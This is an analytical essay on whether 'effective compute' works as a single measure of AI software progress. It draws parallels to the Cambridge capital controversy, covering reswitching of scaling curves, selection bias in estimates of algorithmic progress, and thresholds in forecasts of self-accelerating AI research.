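Training compute is the closest counterpart to the interest rate in the reswitching argument. Reswitching would mean that one training method gives the lowest loss in small and large runs, and another does in between. This can't happen if both methods follow pure power laws with the same loss floor. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms turns both scaling curves into straight lines, which cross at most once.

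Curves with different floors can cross twice. In an invented example, let C₀ be some fixed amount of compute and let

x = (C/C₀)^(−0.1)

so that x falls as compute rises. A "slow" method has loss 1.7 + 0.3x, and a "fast" method has loss 1.9 + 0.1x². The fast method's loss falls more quickly but towards a higher floor. Setting the losses equal gives

x² − 3x + 2 = 0

which has the solutions x = 1 and x = 2. They correspond to C₀ and C₀/1,024, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

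| Training compute | x | Loss, slow method | Loss, fast method | CEG multiplier of the fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₀/59,049 | 3 | 2.600 | 2.800 | 0.28 |
| C₀/1,024 | 2 | 2.300 | 2.300 | 1 |
| C₀/58 | 1.5 | 2.150 | 2.125 | 1.7 |
| C₀ | 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1 |
| 1,024 C₀ | 0.5 | 1.850 | 1.925 | Undefined |

The last column uses the slow method as the reference and holds its compute fixed. The slow method is better below C₀/1,024 and above C₀, and the fast method is better in between. The quadratic equation closely resembles the one in Samuelson's champagne example. A researcher who compared the methods only in very small and very large runs would conclude that the slow one is always better. The fast method's lead is also easy to miss because it never exceeds 0.025 in loss, although it reduces the compute needed by up to a factor of 1.8.

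If there is a single crossing, we can't give the methods one overall ranking by quality. We can still order them by the scale they suit, with one method for small runs and the other for large ones, much as the old capital theory ordered techniques by how much capital they used. With two crossings, that ordering fails too. We can still calculate the effective compute of any finished fast-method model, because the slow method can match it with enough compute. We can't always do the same for a slow-method model, because the fast method can never reach a loss of 1.9 or below.

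Two curves of this type cross at most twice, and they cross twice only if the method with the lower floor also has the smaller exponent. Gundlach and colleagues treat the floor as a property of the text and expect it to be the same for every model trained on that text. Their fits gave a value close to 1.9 for the LSTM and both transformers. The example is therefore unlikely to arise when comparing architectures with plentiful text.

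It is more realistic when text is scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, used only 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation. As they made a single network larger, its loss approached an estimated floor of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of more and more separately trained networks lowered the estimated floor to 3.34, and better settings lowered it to 3.27. Different random seeds changed the single-network estimate by at most 0.02, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

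Researchers usually can't measure floors well enough to predict a distant crossing. Lourie and colleagues estimated the same scaling law several times from separate samples of 128 runs each, and their estimates of the floor varied widely. When they gave each version of the transformer its own floor, the version that normalises afterwards appeared to overtake the version that normalises first, but only far beyond the scales they had tested. When they assumed a shared floor, the version that normalises first stayed ahead. They preferred that version, partly because it did better at the scales they had tested.

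Reasoning training has ceilings instead of floors. Khatri and colleagues describe the share of problems solved by

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B controls how steep the curve is. (A is a score in this formula, not the state of software.) The reciprocal of the gain, 1/(R − R₀), is a constant plus a power law, which is the form of the curves in the invented example. Two recipes with the same starting score can therefore change places twice if the one with the higher ceiling has the smaller B.

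But the ceiling may depend on the choice of formula. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute and finds that both fit extremely well, because the levelling-off usually appears only late in training. Two straight lines cross at most once, so over the range of compute that most developers can afford, the data may not show whether a second crossing is possible.

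Two methods with the same floor can also switch rank twice as compute grows, if one of their curves isn't a pure power law. Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between network size and text gives such a curve, since the gain from replacing it with the Chinchilla balance first shrinks and then grows.

Suppose one developer uses Kaplan's rule with the newer way of marking word order. Another uses the Chinchilla balance with the older way, which needed 1.44 times as much compute in Gundlach and colleagues' test. If this factor is the same at every scale and the two gains multiply, the published formulas imply that the Kaplan developer does better between about 10¹⁷ and about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the Chinchilla developer does better outside that range.

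A developer who knew about both improvements would use both, and would do at least as well as either of the others at every scale. Han and Schefold allowed for this kind of mixing by letting each industry choose its method separately. Software methods are often easy to combine, so double switches between old packages of methods may have little effect on what the best developers can do.

### Reversals in real experiments

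Single reversals are common. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared about 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions. As they increased compute, the unfiltered text went from worst to best. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text, so training on it repeated the same passages many more times. Extrapolating from larger samples, they predict that a full archive of 240 trillion tokens would overtake a version filtered by one standard method at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest pre-training run they cite.

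The same thing happens in models that learn to match pictures with captions. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found that a popular filter raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered data did better. When they compared versions of another filter, the strictest was best in the shortest runs and worst in the longest.

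These reversals happen mainly because strict filters run out of fresh data. More compute makes this problem worse, so there is little reason to expect a strict filter to become best again in even larger runs. The experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) support this. The best share of text to keep rose steadily with compute, so each degree of filtering was best over only one range of compute. The share grew in proportion to C^0.25 for one collection and C^0.14 for another, so a tenfold increase in compute meant keeping about 1.8 or 1.4 times as much text, respectively.

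The ranking of repetition counts can also reverse with model scale. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating a Wikipedia-based dataset 36 times gave a lower loss than repeating it 24 times in a model with 35 million parameters. With 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.139 lower with 24 repetitions than with 36.

The results of Tay and colleagues come closest to an observed double reversal. The table shows SuperGLUE scores for the plain transformer and three variants. One adds gated units, which control how much of a signal passes through a layer. Another uses a mixture of softmaxes, a more flexible way of turning the network's output into probabilities. The third is the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search.

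| Size | Plain | Gated units | Mixture of softmaxes | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 74.3 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 82.9 | 81.4 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer shows an ordinary single reversal, since it leads at the two smallest sizes and trails at the others. The version with gated units leads at the three smallest sizes, falls four points behind at the large size, and leads again at the largest. This apparent reswitching probably arose because the extra training on the tests went badly for the large gated model. That model scored slightly lower than the base gated model, which has a third as many parameters, and the same happened on the two other sets of tests. Its pre-training loss, however, was better than both the base gated model's and the large plain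 transformer's.

The mixture of softmaxes changes places with the plain transformer three times, but it trails by only 0.1 points each time. Noise alone will often make two methods this close swap places. None of these studies has found a convincing double reversal, which would need repeated runs at three or more well-separated scales, with differences larger than the variation between runs.

### Finished models and the history of discovery

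Robinson objected to inferring a process of accumulation from a series of separate equilibria. AI researchers do something similar when they estimate the pace of discovery from finished models. Ho and colleagues compared models published between 2012 and 2023 and attributed gains not explained by scale to calendar time. A finished model doesn't show which methods its developers tried and rejected, or whether its advantage comes from a new idea or from using an old idea at a larger scale.

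Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute may explain most of what looks like a trend over time. Compute rose as time passed, so comparing finished models can hardly separate the two effects. The distinction matters for forecasting what happens when compute stops growing. If time predicts discovery well, software should keep improving at its usual rate, but if progress came from compute, much of the measured improvement should stop too.

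Robinson's claim that an economy's path affects where it ends up has a close parallel in research. Forethought suggests that larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. Suppose the transformer's inventors had built it so badly that it needed ten times as much compute. It would have looked worse than an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, where its advantage should have been about 7×, and they might have dropped it. But it would still have been about nine times better than an LSTM trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, where the advantage is 93×.

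Estimates of progress at fixed compute therefore don't fully answer Robinson's objection. They measure how well methods discovered while compute was growing would have worked at one scale. With less compute, researchers might have discovered different methods, or the same ones later.

Another part of Robinson's objection applies less to AI. When the interest rate changed, the champagne producers still had cellars full of brandy made for the old technique. A developer can usually train the next model from scratch, so a badly designed old model needn't limit the new one. But when developers train on the outputs of earlier models, or add reasoning training to an existing network, what they can build next depends more on what they built before.

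### What has no counterpart

The critics of capital theory attacked an explanation of interest and profits. Effective compute doesn't explain the price of compute or anybody's income, so the three parables about capital have no equivalent. If no single quantity of capital exists, a theory of how income is distributed is undermined, whereas without a single quantity of effective compute we lose a convenient measurement but can go back to the separate scaling curves.

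Wicksell effects have no direct counterpart either. A higher interest rate changes the value of a machine that hasn't physically changed, but it doesn't change the number of operations in a finished training run or the model's test score, so effective compute stays the same.

Economists also had to assume that competitive firms choose the cheapest technique at current prices. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that researchers have tuned each method properly, because a scaling curve is supposed to show the best result for each amount of compute. This assumption often fails in small experiments. Lourie and colleagues couldn't see a scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each scale. With 64 combinations the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result in a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1%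 in one with 134 million. Some apparent reversals may therefore show only that one method was harder to tune at small sizes.

The most useful difference is that AI researchers can run controlled experiments. With a few processors, they can train an LSTM today on the same text as a transformer, whereas Solow couldn't rerun American economic history with older machines. Researchers can use these experiments to check estimates that come from finished models. For the transformer's gain, Ho and colleagues' project produced both the early figure of 7.2× and the 60× that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The experiments, extended to 2017 scale, support the higher figure.

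However, the compute needed for experiments rises quickly with model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Researchers can therefore search thoroughly only at small scales, while forecasters mostly want to know about the largest models. For those, they still have to rely on extrapolation or on comparisons that weren't designed as experiments.

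### AI as a mixture of capital goods

Some economists now treat AI as a kind of capital, which brings back questions that effective compute avoids. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) define AI capital as a combination of software, data and computing equipment. National accounts already record these assets, but don't group them into a separate category for AI. Bontadini and colleagues argue that a working AI model depends on all three together, so they want one price for what the finished system can do, whichever part became better or cheaper, rather than a separate price for each part.

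They calculate it by dividing the observed price of AI services by an index of capability. If the price halves and capability triples, the quality-adjusted price falls to one sixth of its earlier level. This measure resembles effective compute in that one figure covers every source of improvement. It also needs a single scale of capability, and choosing which tasks to include is just as difficult.

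In their model, the output of firms that use AI depends on AI capital, other capital, labour and organisational capital, which includes redesigned business processes and staff training. The model treats AI capital as one stock. By Leontief's condition, this works only if the trade-off between software, data and compute doesn't depend on the other inputs, which the model assumes. Suppose instead that better AI models are especially useful to firms that have reorganised their work, while extra compute helps all firms equally. The trade-off between AI models and compute would then differ from firm to firm, and no single figure for AI capital would be right for all of them.

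Bontadini and colleagues discuss another aggregation problem. A few companies make most of the investment in leading AI models, so economy-wide figures may mainly reflect those companies. An estimate of how easily AI replaces labour could therefore be accurate for them but misleading for other firms. Many of those other firms rent AI through cloud services, which the accounts often record as a running cost instead of capital.

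Their work also deals with the division of income, which was central to the Cambridge controversy. If AI becomes cheaper relative to wages, its share of income can rise or fall, depending on the elasticity of substitution σ between AI capital and labour. Suppose the rental price of AI capital halves while wages stay the same. In their two-input formula, the ratio of AI's income to labour's income is multiplied by 2^(σ−1), so it rises by 41% if σ is 1.5 and falls by 29% if σ is 0.5. Robinson objected to using an aggregate of unlike assets to explain incomes, as such calculations do.

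The interest rate comes back as well. The yearly cost of using an asset is

user cost = P(i + δ − g)

where P is the asset's price, i the required rate of return, δ the rate at which the asset loses value through age, and g the yearly change in the price of a new one. Suppose a company has a data-centre building and a trained model, each worth 100. The building loses 5% of its value a year and the model 50%, and prices of new ones don't change. If the required return is 5%, the user costs are 10 for the building and 55 for the model. If the required return is 15%, they are 20 and 65.

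Now suppose the company adds a second building of the same kind and keeps the same model. With user costs as weights, this same physical change raises its capital services by 15% at the lower rate of return (from 65 to 75) and by 24% at the higher one (from 85 to 105).

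## Whether a good statistical fit justifies the single number

Most economists who kept using a single quantity of capital after 1966 defended it on practical grounds. Solow wrote that year that he had never thought the aggregate production function could be rigorously justified. He called it either an illuminating parable or "a mere device for handling data", which economists should use only as long as it gave good empirical results and nothing better came along. Forecasters can defend effective compute in the same way. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks software efficiency probably improves severalfold each year, because different methods all yield estimates of rapid growth.

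A good fit supports a formula only if a wrong formula would have fitted badly. Aggregate production functions can fit well even when they are wrong, so their good fit is very weak evidence. The trend in effective compute is better evidence that models are improving than that software accounts for a particular share of the improvement, but AI researchers can check that share with experiments.

### Fisher's simulated economies

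The most common aggregate production function is the Cobb–Douglas function,

Q = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

where Q is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the state of technology and a is a constant between 0 and 1. If competition pays capital and labour their marginal products, a is also the share of income that goes to profits. Solow fitted a curve of this kind to American data in 1957. After he had removed the effect of technical change, it explained more than 99.9% of the variation in output per worker.

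Franklin Fisher (1970), in *Aggregate production functions and the explanation of wages*, used computer simulations to find out why such functions fit so well. He deliberately broke the conditions he had derived for a capital aggregate. All the industries in his simulated economy made the same product and hired from the same pool of workers, but each had its own type of machine and its own Cobb–Douglas function. Workers moved between industries until one more worker would add the same output anywhere. Fisher then combined the machines into one index, valuing each type at its average return over the 20 simulated years.

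Fisher ran his simulated economy 1,010 times. In some runs technology improved while the number of machines stayed fixed, and in others the number of machines changed while technology stayed fixed. Whenever labour's share of income happened to stay roughly constant, an aggregate Cobb–Douglas function fitted the totals and predicted wages well, although no true aggregate existed. Fisher concluded that the function works because labour's share is stable, whereas many economists had believed that the share is stable because the economy has a Cobb–Douglas production function.

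### The humbug production function

The explanation is a piece of bookkeeping, which Shaikh, in *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, set out in 1974 and expanded in 1980. The value of output always equals wages plus profits. If w is the wage, r the rate of profit, q output per worker and k the value of capital per worker, then

q = w + rk

Let s = rk/q be the share of profits. Writing growth rates as g with a subscript, the same equation implies

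g_q = [(1 − s) · g_w + s · g_r] + s · g_k

If we call the part in square brackets the growth rate of B, and s is constant, adding up the growth over time gives

q = c · B · k^s

where c is a constant. Multiplying both sides by L turns this into Q = cB · K^s · L^(1−s), a Cobb–Douglas function with B in the place of technology. Its marginal product of capital is sQ/K, which equals r by the definition of s. So we have a production function in which capital seems to earn exactly what it contributes, and we assumed nothing about production.

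Shaikh made the point memorable by inventing an economy whose output and capital per worker spell the word HUMBUG when plotted against each other. He gave it the American profit shares from Solow's study and applied Solow's method. These are its first five years:

| Year | Output per worker | Capital per worker | "Technology" (B) | Output per worker divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
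| 1910 | 0.70 | 2.00 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| 1911 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 1912 | 0.70 | 2.00 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| 1913 | 0.70 | 2.10 | 0.860 | 0.814 |

From 1909 to 1912, output falls by a quarter and partly recovers, while capital per worker doesn't change. The method treats the whole fall and recovery as technology getting worse and then better, so the last column stays at 0.800. Over the whole period, a Cobb–Douglas curve explains about 99% of the variation in the last column. Its exponent is 0.34, the average profit share.

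Shaikh could even work out Solow's own result without a regression. Let f be output per worker with technical change removed. From the average profit share and the figures for the first year, the algebra predicts

ln f = −0.725 + 0.35 ln k

Solow's regression had given −0.729 and 0.353.

*Humbug and the Cambridge* (Harcourt 2015) describes the exchange that followed. Solow replied in 1974 that Shaikh had misunderstood him. He said his method was "in no sense a test" of aggregate production functions, and only showed how to interpret the figures if we assume that such a function produced them. He also ran a linear regression on the Humbug data, which fit very poorly and gave a negative coefficient on capital. Shaikh answered that a linear form is a convenient assumption that Solow needed to justify.

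Solow's regression shows that the identity guarantees a good fit only when B can follow any path. In the Humbug economy B jumps up and down, so a formula in which technology improves steadily doesn't fit. But passing this stricter test still reveals little about production, because the result depends mostly on how steadily wages and profits grow. Felipe and Holz (2001), in *Why do Aggregate Production Functions Work?*, found that a Cobb–Douglas function with a steady time trend still fits when profit and wage shares vary quite a lot. When it fails, the usual reason is that the growth rates of wages and profits vary.

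### Useful but wrong

Solow's 1966 defence is a form of instrumentalism, the view that we should judge a theory by its predictions rather than the truth of its assumptions. Charles Ferguson took a similar position in 1969. He accepted the Cambridge criticism as logically valid, but thought that only statistical work could show whether it mattered. Until then, he trusted the aggregate theory, though he called relying on it "a matter of faith".

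Shaikh's identity weakens this defence, because the statistical work Ferguson was waiting for would have looked favourable in almost any economy with stable wage and profit shares. Solow had promised to give up the aggregate production function when it stopped giving good results, but the identity makes bad results unlikely even when the function is wrong.

The aggregate production function is also hard to defend as an approximation. Felipe and McCombie (2024), in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"*, restate Fisher's view that a formula can fit well over a limited range without coming close to the true technical relations. It would approximate those relations only if the economy came close to meeting the aggregation conditions. In a 1970 survey, Ishaq Nadiri similarly attributed the reasonable results of aggregate functions mainly to the narrow range over which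 the totals move.

Fisher was less strict in practice than in theory. In 1977 he, Solow and Kearl repeated the simulations with a more general production function. They concluded that aggregate functions are often too useful to give up, but advised economists to handle them "gingerly".

### Time and scale

The statistical trend in AI software has a different weakness, because the compute used to train leading models grew about 4.1× a year while developers were also improving their methods. If every model had followed this growth path exactly, no statistical method could have separated the effects of more compute from those of better methods.

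To see why, suppose the loss L falls according to

ln(L − E) = constant − p · ln C − h · t

where E is the loss floor, C is training compute, t is time in years, p is the effect of compute and h is the effect of better software. One year of software progress is then worth multiplying compute by exp(h/p). With compute growing 4.1× a year, the left side falls by p · ln 4.1 + h a year. We can observe this sum, but many values of p and h are consistent with it.

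Growth in compute alone gives a yearly fall of about 0.131 on Gundlach and colleagues' scaling curve for modern transformers, where the exponent p is 0.093. The table shows three ways to explain a fall of this size. The second uses their exponent for LSTMs, and the third uses an arbitrary lower value.

| Assumed effect of compute (p) | Implied software progress per year | Next year's fall in L − E if compute grows 4.1× | Next year's fall in L − E if compute stays the same |
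|---|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | None | 12% | 0% |
| 0.067 | 1.7× | 12% | 3.6% |
| 0.040 | 6.5× | 12% | 7.2% |

All three explanations fit the past data perfectly and give the same forecast for a normal year, even though their rates of software progress range from none to 6.5× a year. Their forecasts differ only when compute stops growing at its usual rate.

Real models don't all lie on one growth path, since developers released both large and small ones in most years. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that this should in principle allow Ho and colleagues to separate software from scale, but thought that the strong correlation between time and compute makes their results very noisy. Even with more data of the same kind, a further problem would remain, because developers choose how large to make their models and the choice may depend on how good their software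 is.

### Whitfill's selection bias

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues' 2024 model gives all developers equally good software at any one time. Whitfill adds a term ε for how much better or worse a developer's software is than the average for that year. To keep the algebra short, the note considers only the amount of training text D, and ignores the loss floor and the limited size of the network. The loss is then

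ln L = ln B − β · ln D − β_year · (Y − Y₀) − β · ε

where Y is the year, B is a constant, β is the effect of more text and β_year is the effect of time. The yearly growth rate of software efficiency is β_year/β. A researcher who doesn't observe ε has to leave it out of the regression, which does no harm if it is unrelated to D. Otherwise, in a large sample, the estimate of β approaches

β · [1 + Cov(ln D, ε)/V]

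where Cov is the covariance and V is the variance in ln D that the date doesn't explain.

If developers with better software use less text than others in the same year, models trained on little text do surprisingly well. Text then seems to matter less than it does, and the estimate of β is too low. The regression therefore attributes less of the fall in losses over the years to text and more to time, so the estimate of β_year is too high. Both errors exaggerate software progress. If developers with better software use more text, β is overestimated and β_year underestimated, and both errors understate software progress.

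Whitfill doesn't know which case is more common. Companies that are good at collecting text may be good at everything else, but a company with better software can release the leading model while training on less text than its rivals. In simulations that used the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when the correlation between ε and ln D was −0.5, and at 16.5% when it was +0.5. Whitfill warns that these numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

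A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compared three families of language models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, replied that Gopher's much larger collection of books might explain this. Whatever the reason, a statistical model that assumes equal software within each year and steady improvement between years can't explain the result.

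Whitfill's most alarming number comes from comparing estimates of β. Experiments that hold the software fixed, and so avoid selection bias, give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is β_year/β, this suggests that Ho and colleagues overstate the rate by a factor of about nine. Applying that factor to the whole estimate of 3× a year would leave only about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

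There is another reason not to simply divide by nine. The calculation corrects β and leaves β_year alone, but in Whitfill's equations the two errors are linked. If d is the yearly growth in ln D, then

(estimated β) · d + (estimated β_year) = β · d + β_year

because the regression always reproduces the average yearly fall in loss. Ho and colleagues' estimate of β_year/β is about 0.9 by Whitfill's account, so their β_year is about 0.036. With a true β of 0.37, the true β_year would be 0.036 − 0.33d. This is negative if training sets grew by more than about 12% a year. They grew much faster than that, so software would have been getting worse. Selection bias alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37, at least in this simplified model. The gap is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but it doesn't provide a corrected one.

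In the review for Epoch AI, Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate of 6× a year avoids part of the problem, because its figure for the effect of compute comes from Meta's LLaMA families, within which software hardly varies. Whitfill's general solution is to assign compute or algorithms at random in experiments. Researchers could also look for events that changed a developer's compute but not its software quality, such as, perhaps, a delayed chip delivery.

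### Three estimates of about the same size

Byrnes opens *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* with three estimates that correspond to halving times of six to eight months, and argues that their agreement gives little reason to trust them more, because each has a different explanation.

The first is Ho and colleagues' estimate for training. Byrnes, following Gundlach and colleagues, thinks it mostly reflects developers getting more out of the transformer as they built larger models.

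The second is Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year. Over the seven years he had worked on transformers, this rate would compound to about 16,000×, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, add up to perhaps 10×. Some of the remaining gain may be counted twice. If engineers adapt their training methods to new chips that do faster, less precise arithmetic, the company can count the saving as better software when outsiders have already counted it as better hardware.

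Byrnes attributes the third figure, the fall in the price of running a model of fixed quality, mainly to distillation. One developer might distil an older Claude model into a network of 100 billion parameters, and another might distil a newer, better Claude model into a network of 40 billion parameters that gets the same benchmark scores. The second network is much cheaper to run, even if training efficiency hasn't improved.

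If Byrnes is right, the three figures measure different things, so there is no single rate for them to confirm.

One commenter thought Byrnes should have counted reasoning training as an efficiency gain, since it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. Byrnes answered that this doesn't support the first figure, because Ho and colleagues based it on prediction loss, not benchmarks. Another commenter listed many recent techniques that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including the Muon optimiser, which the commenter credited with a gain of about 2×. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their study deliberately stopped in 2023. Others noted that Amodei was guessing the current rate, which may be higher than in earlier years. Byrnes changed the wording but still thinks Amodei's account implies a total of at least 3,000×.

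Ho gives more weight to agreement between methods than Byrnes does, and includes Amodei's guess as supporting evidence. I think Byrnes has the stronger argument. Agreement protects against errors that affect only one method, but most of these estimates compare finished models from a period when compute was growing quickly, so they can share the same bias.

Ho's more persuasive evidence is a direct comparison of two OpenAI models that took about the same amount of compute to train. gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimates from this that efficiency improved 2× to 5× a year. A difference in the two models' training compute can't explain the improvement. But it could still come partly from the compute that went into larger models, if OpenAI used their outputs to train gpt-oss-20b.

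### Where AI differs from the humbug economy

No accounting identity connects the data behind effective compute in the way that one connects output and income. Researchers measure a model's loss, training compute and release date separately. If losses varied as erratically as output in the Humbug economy, a scaling law with a steady time trend would fit them badly.

AI researchers also have better units, because they can count physical quantities such as operations and tokens. In simulations that Felipe and McCombie ran with a colleague, regressions on physical quantities recovered the true effects of capital and labour. When the regressions used money values instead, the estimates moved towards the shares of income, as the identity predicts.

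A milder form of the humbug problem remains. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues calculated each leading model's software quality as a remainder, like Solow's measure of technology. It can take whatever value makes the equation balance, so we could calculate it even for meaningless scores. Researchers can test whether compute has the same effect with different software. The estimated effect differed among the three Meta families, which is the kind of warning sign that the identity hides in economics.

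Researchers can also test the single number by retraining old methods at larger scale. If the transformer's advantage of about 14× at 10¹⁷ FLOP is a true multiplier, it should still be about 14× over an LSTM trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' scaling curves predict about 50×. One set of well-tuned runs at the larger scale could distinguish between these predictions, and 10¹⁹ FLOP is tiny compared with a modern training run. The result would not show what happens at 10²⁵ FLOP, but this would be a much harder test than fitting another curve to published models.

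In a related experiment, volunteers have competed since May 2024 to train the smallest version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss, on a fixed dataset, as quickly as possible. The size of the model doesn't change, so better results can't come from scaling it up. But the competition measures time, so it rewards better use of the hardware as well as better learning.

### What the trend can predict

A Cobb–Douglas function fitted to an economy with stable income shares can forecast output well for as long as wages, profits and capital keep growing as before. A government can't use it to predict how doubling the capital stock would change wages, because the exponent comes from the division of income and may be a poor measure of what more machines would produce.

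The trend in effective compute has the same limit. It can support a forecast of how good the best models will be next year if developers keep increasing compute at the usual rate and choosing model sizes for the usual reasons. The forecast can be right even if the split between software and scale is wrong, because errors in the two parts cancel out, so a successful forecast isn't evidence for the split. A researcher could fit the model to data up to 2020 and accurately predict 2021 to 2023 with any row of the earlier table, since compute kept growing in those years.

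Similarly, if the compute needed to match last year's best model has been falling at some rate, we can extrapolate that rate to estimate when smaller companies will catch up. This works only while the leading companies keep producing better models for others to learn from.

Other questions require knowing how each method responds to compute. They include what would happen under a legal limit on training compute or a shortage of chips, how much a developer with a fixed budget can gain from newer methods, and what would happen if compute suddenly increased a hundredfold. To answer them, forecasters need a separate scaling curve for each method, measured with equal tuning, and some idea of which improvements depend on scale.

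Recent experience provides a first, rough test. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before the review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely explanation. If so, the first row of the table, in which all progress comes from scale, is wrong for recent models. But some of the better data comes from other models, and the usual training figures leave out the compute used to produce it, so total compute may have grown more than they show.

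## What the single number does to forecasts of self-accelerating AI research

AI companies already use their own models to help develop better ones. If AI systems did all of this work, better software would give a company more or better AI researchers, which would then improve the software again. Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case where progress keeps accelerating without more chips or staff. Their forecasting models usually describe software with a single number, and whether they predict an explosion depends largely on how fast that number has grown compared with research effort.

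### The threshold

In the simplest model, software efficiency S multiplies a fixed stock of chips to give effective compute, which determines how much research the AI systems can do in a year. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times S doubles when cumulative research effort K doubles once. In suitable units, S = K^r. If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, the effort they add each year is proportional to S, so

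dK/dt = K^r

Each doubling of K then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and if r is 0.8, it takes 15% more. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is therefore r = 1. If r stayed at 1.2 and the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Software presumably has limits, so a real explosion would eventually stop.

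Nobody can observe r in a company run by AI researchers, because no such company exists yet. Forecasters estimate it from the years when humans did the research:

r = (growth rate of software efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

Both rates are in logarithms, so software that improves 3× a year grows at a rate of ln 3, or 1.10.

### One number or two

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, uses effective compute throughout. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run as

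software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

and uses the result to determine what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best guess, a run equivalent to 10³² FLOP with 2020 software produces AI that can do 20% of these tasks, and 10³⁶ FLOP produces AI that can do them all. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on software and hardware, which raises effective compute faster. In the best-guess simulation, this feedback cuts the time between the two levels from about twelve years to about five.

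Davidson also uses the software figure to calculate how many AI workers a given stock of chips can run. Doubling the figure therefore makes AI workers both more capable and more numerous, although many real improvements do only one or the other.

Davidson estimates that software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. This assumes that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which Davidson calls conservative because most measurements in particular fields suggest one to two years. If it doubled every year, with the same growth in spending, it would double about 3.1 times for each doubling of cumulative spending.

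Tadepalli objects to models in which quantity can always make up for quality. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead has two variables: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research each unit of compute yields on those tasks.

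An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, which means the returns to each must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, while improving capability alone forces the company to spread the same compute over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli doesn't treat that figure as the probability of an explosion.

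The efficiency estimate still depends on a single pooled growth rate. Dividing each of the underlying estimates by Tadepalli's figure for research growth gives returns of about 1.4 for inference prices, 1.1 for computer vision and only 0.1 for gains that don't depend on scale. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs.

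### How the estimate crosses the threshold

In a review for Epoch AI, Ho points out that some estimates of r assume software progress of 3× a year, and now thinks the rate is closer to 10×. If research effort grew equally fast in both cases, this correction raises r by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, because r counts doublings. That is less than the "several-fold" increase Ho expects. r rises by even less if the 10× rate applies only to recent years in which research effort also grew faster.

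The table below shows r for several rates of software progress. The 50% annual growth in research effort is illustrative. The 136% is Tadepalli's estimate, based on staff numbers at leading AI companies.

| Software progress per year | r if research effort grows 50% a year | r if research effort grows 136% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 63% | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| 2.5× | 2.3 | 1.07 |
| 3× | 2.7 | 1.3 |
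| 10× | 5.7 | 2.7 |

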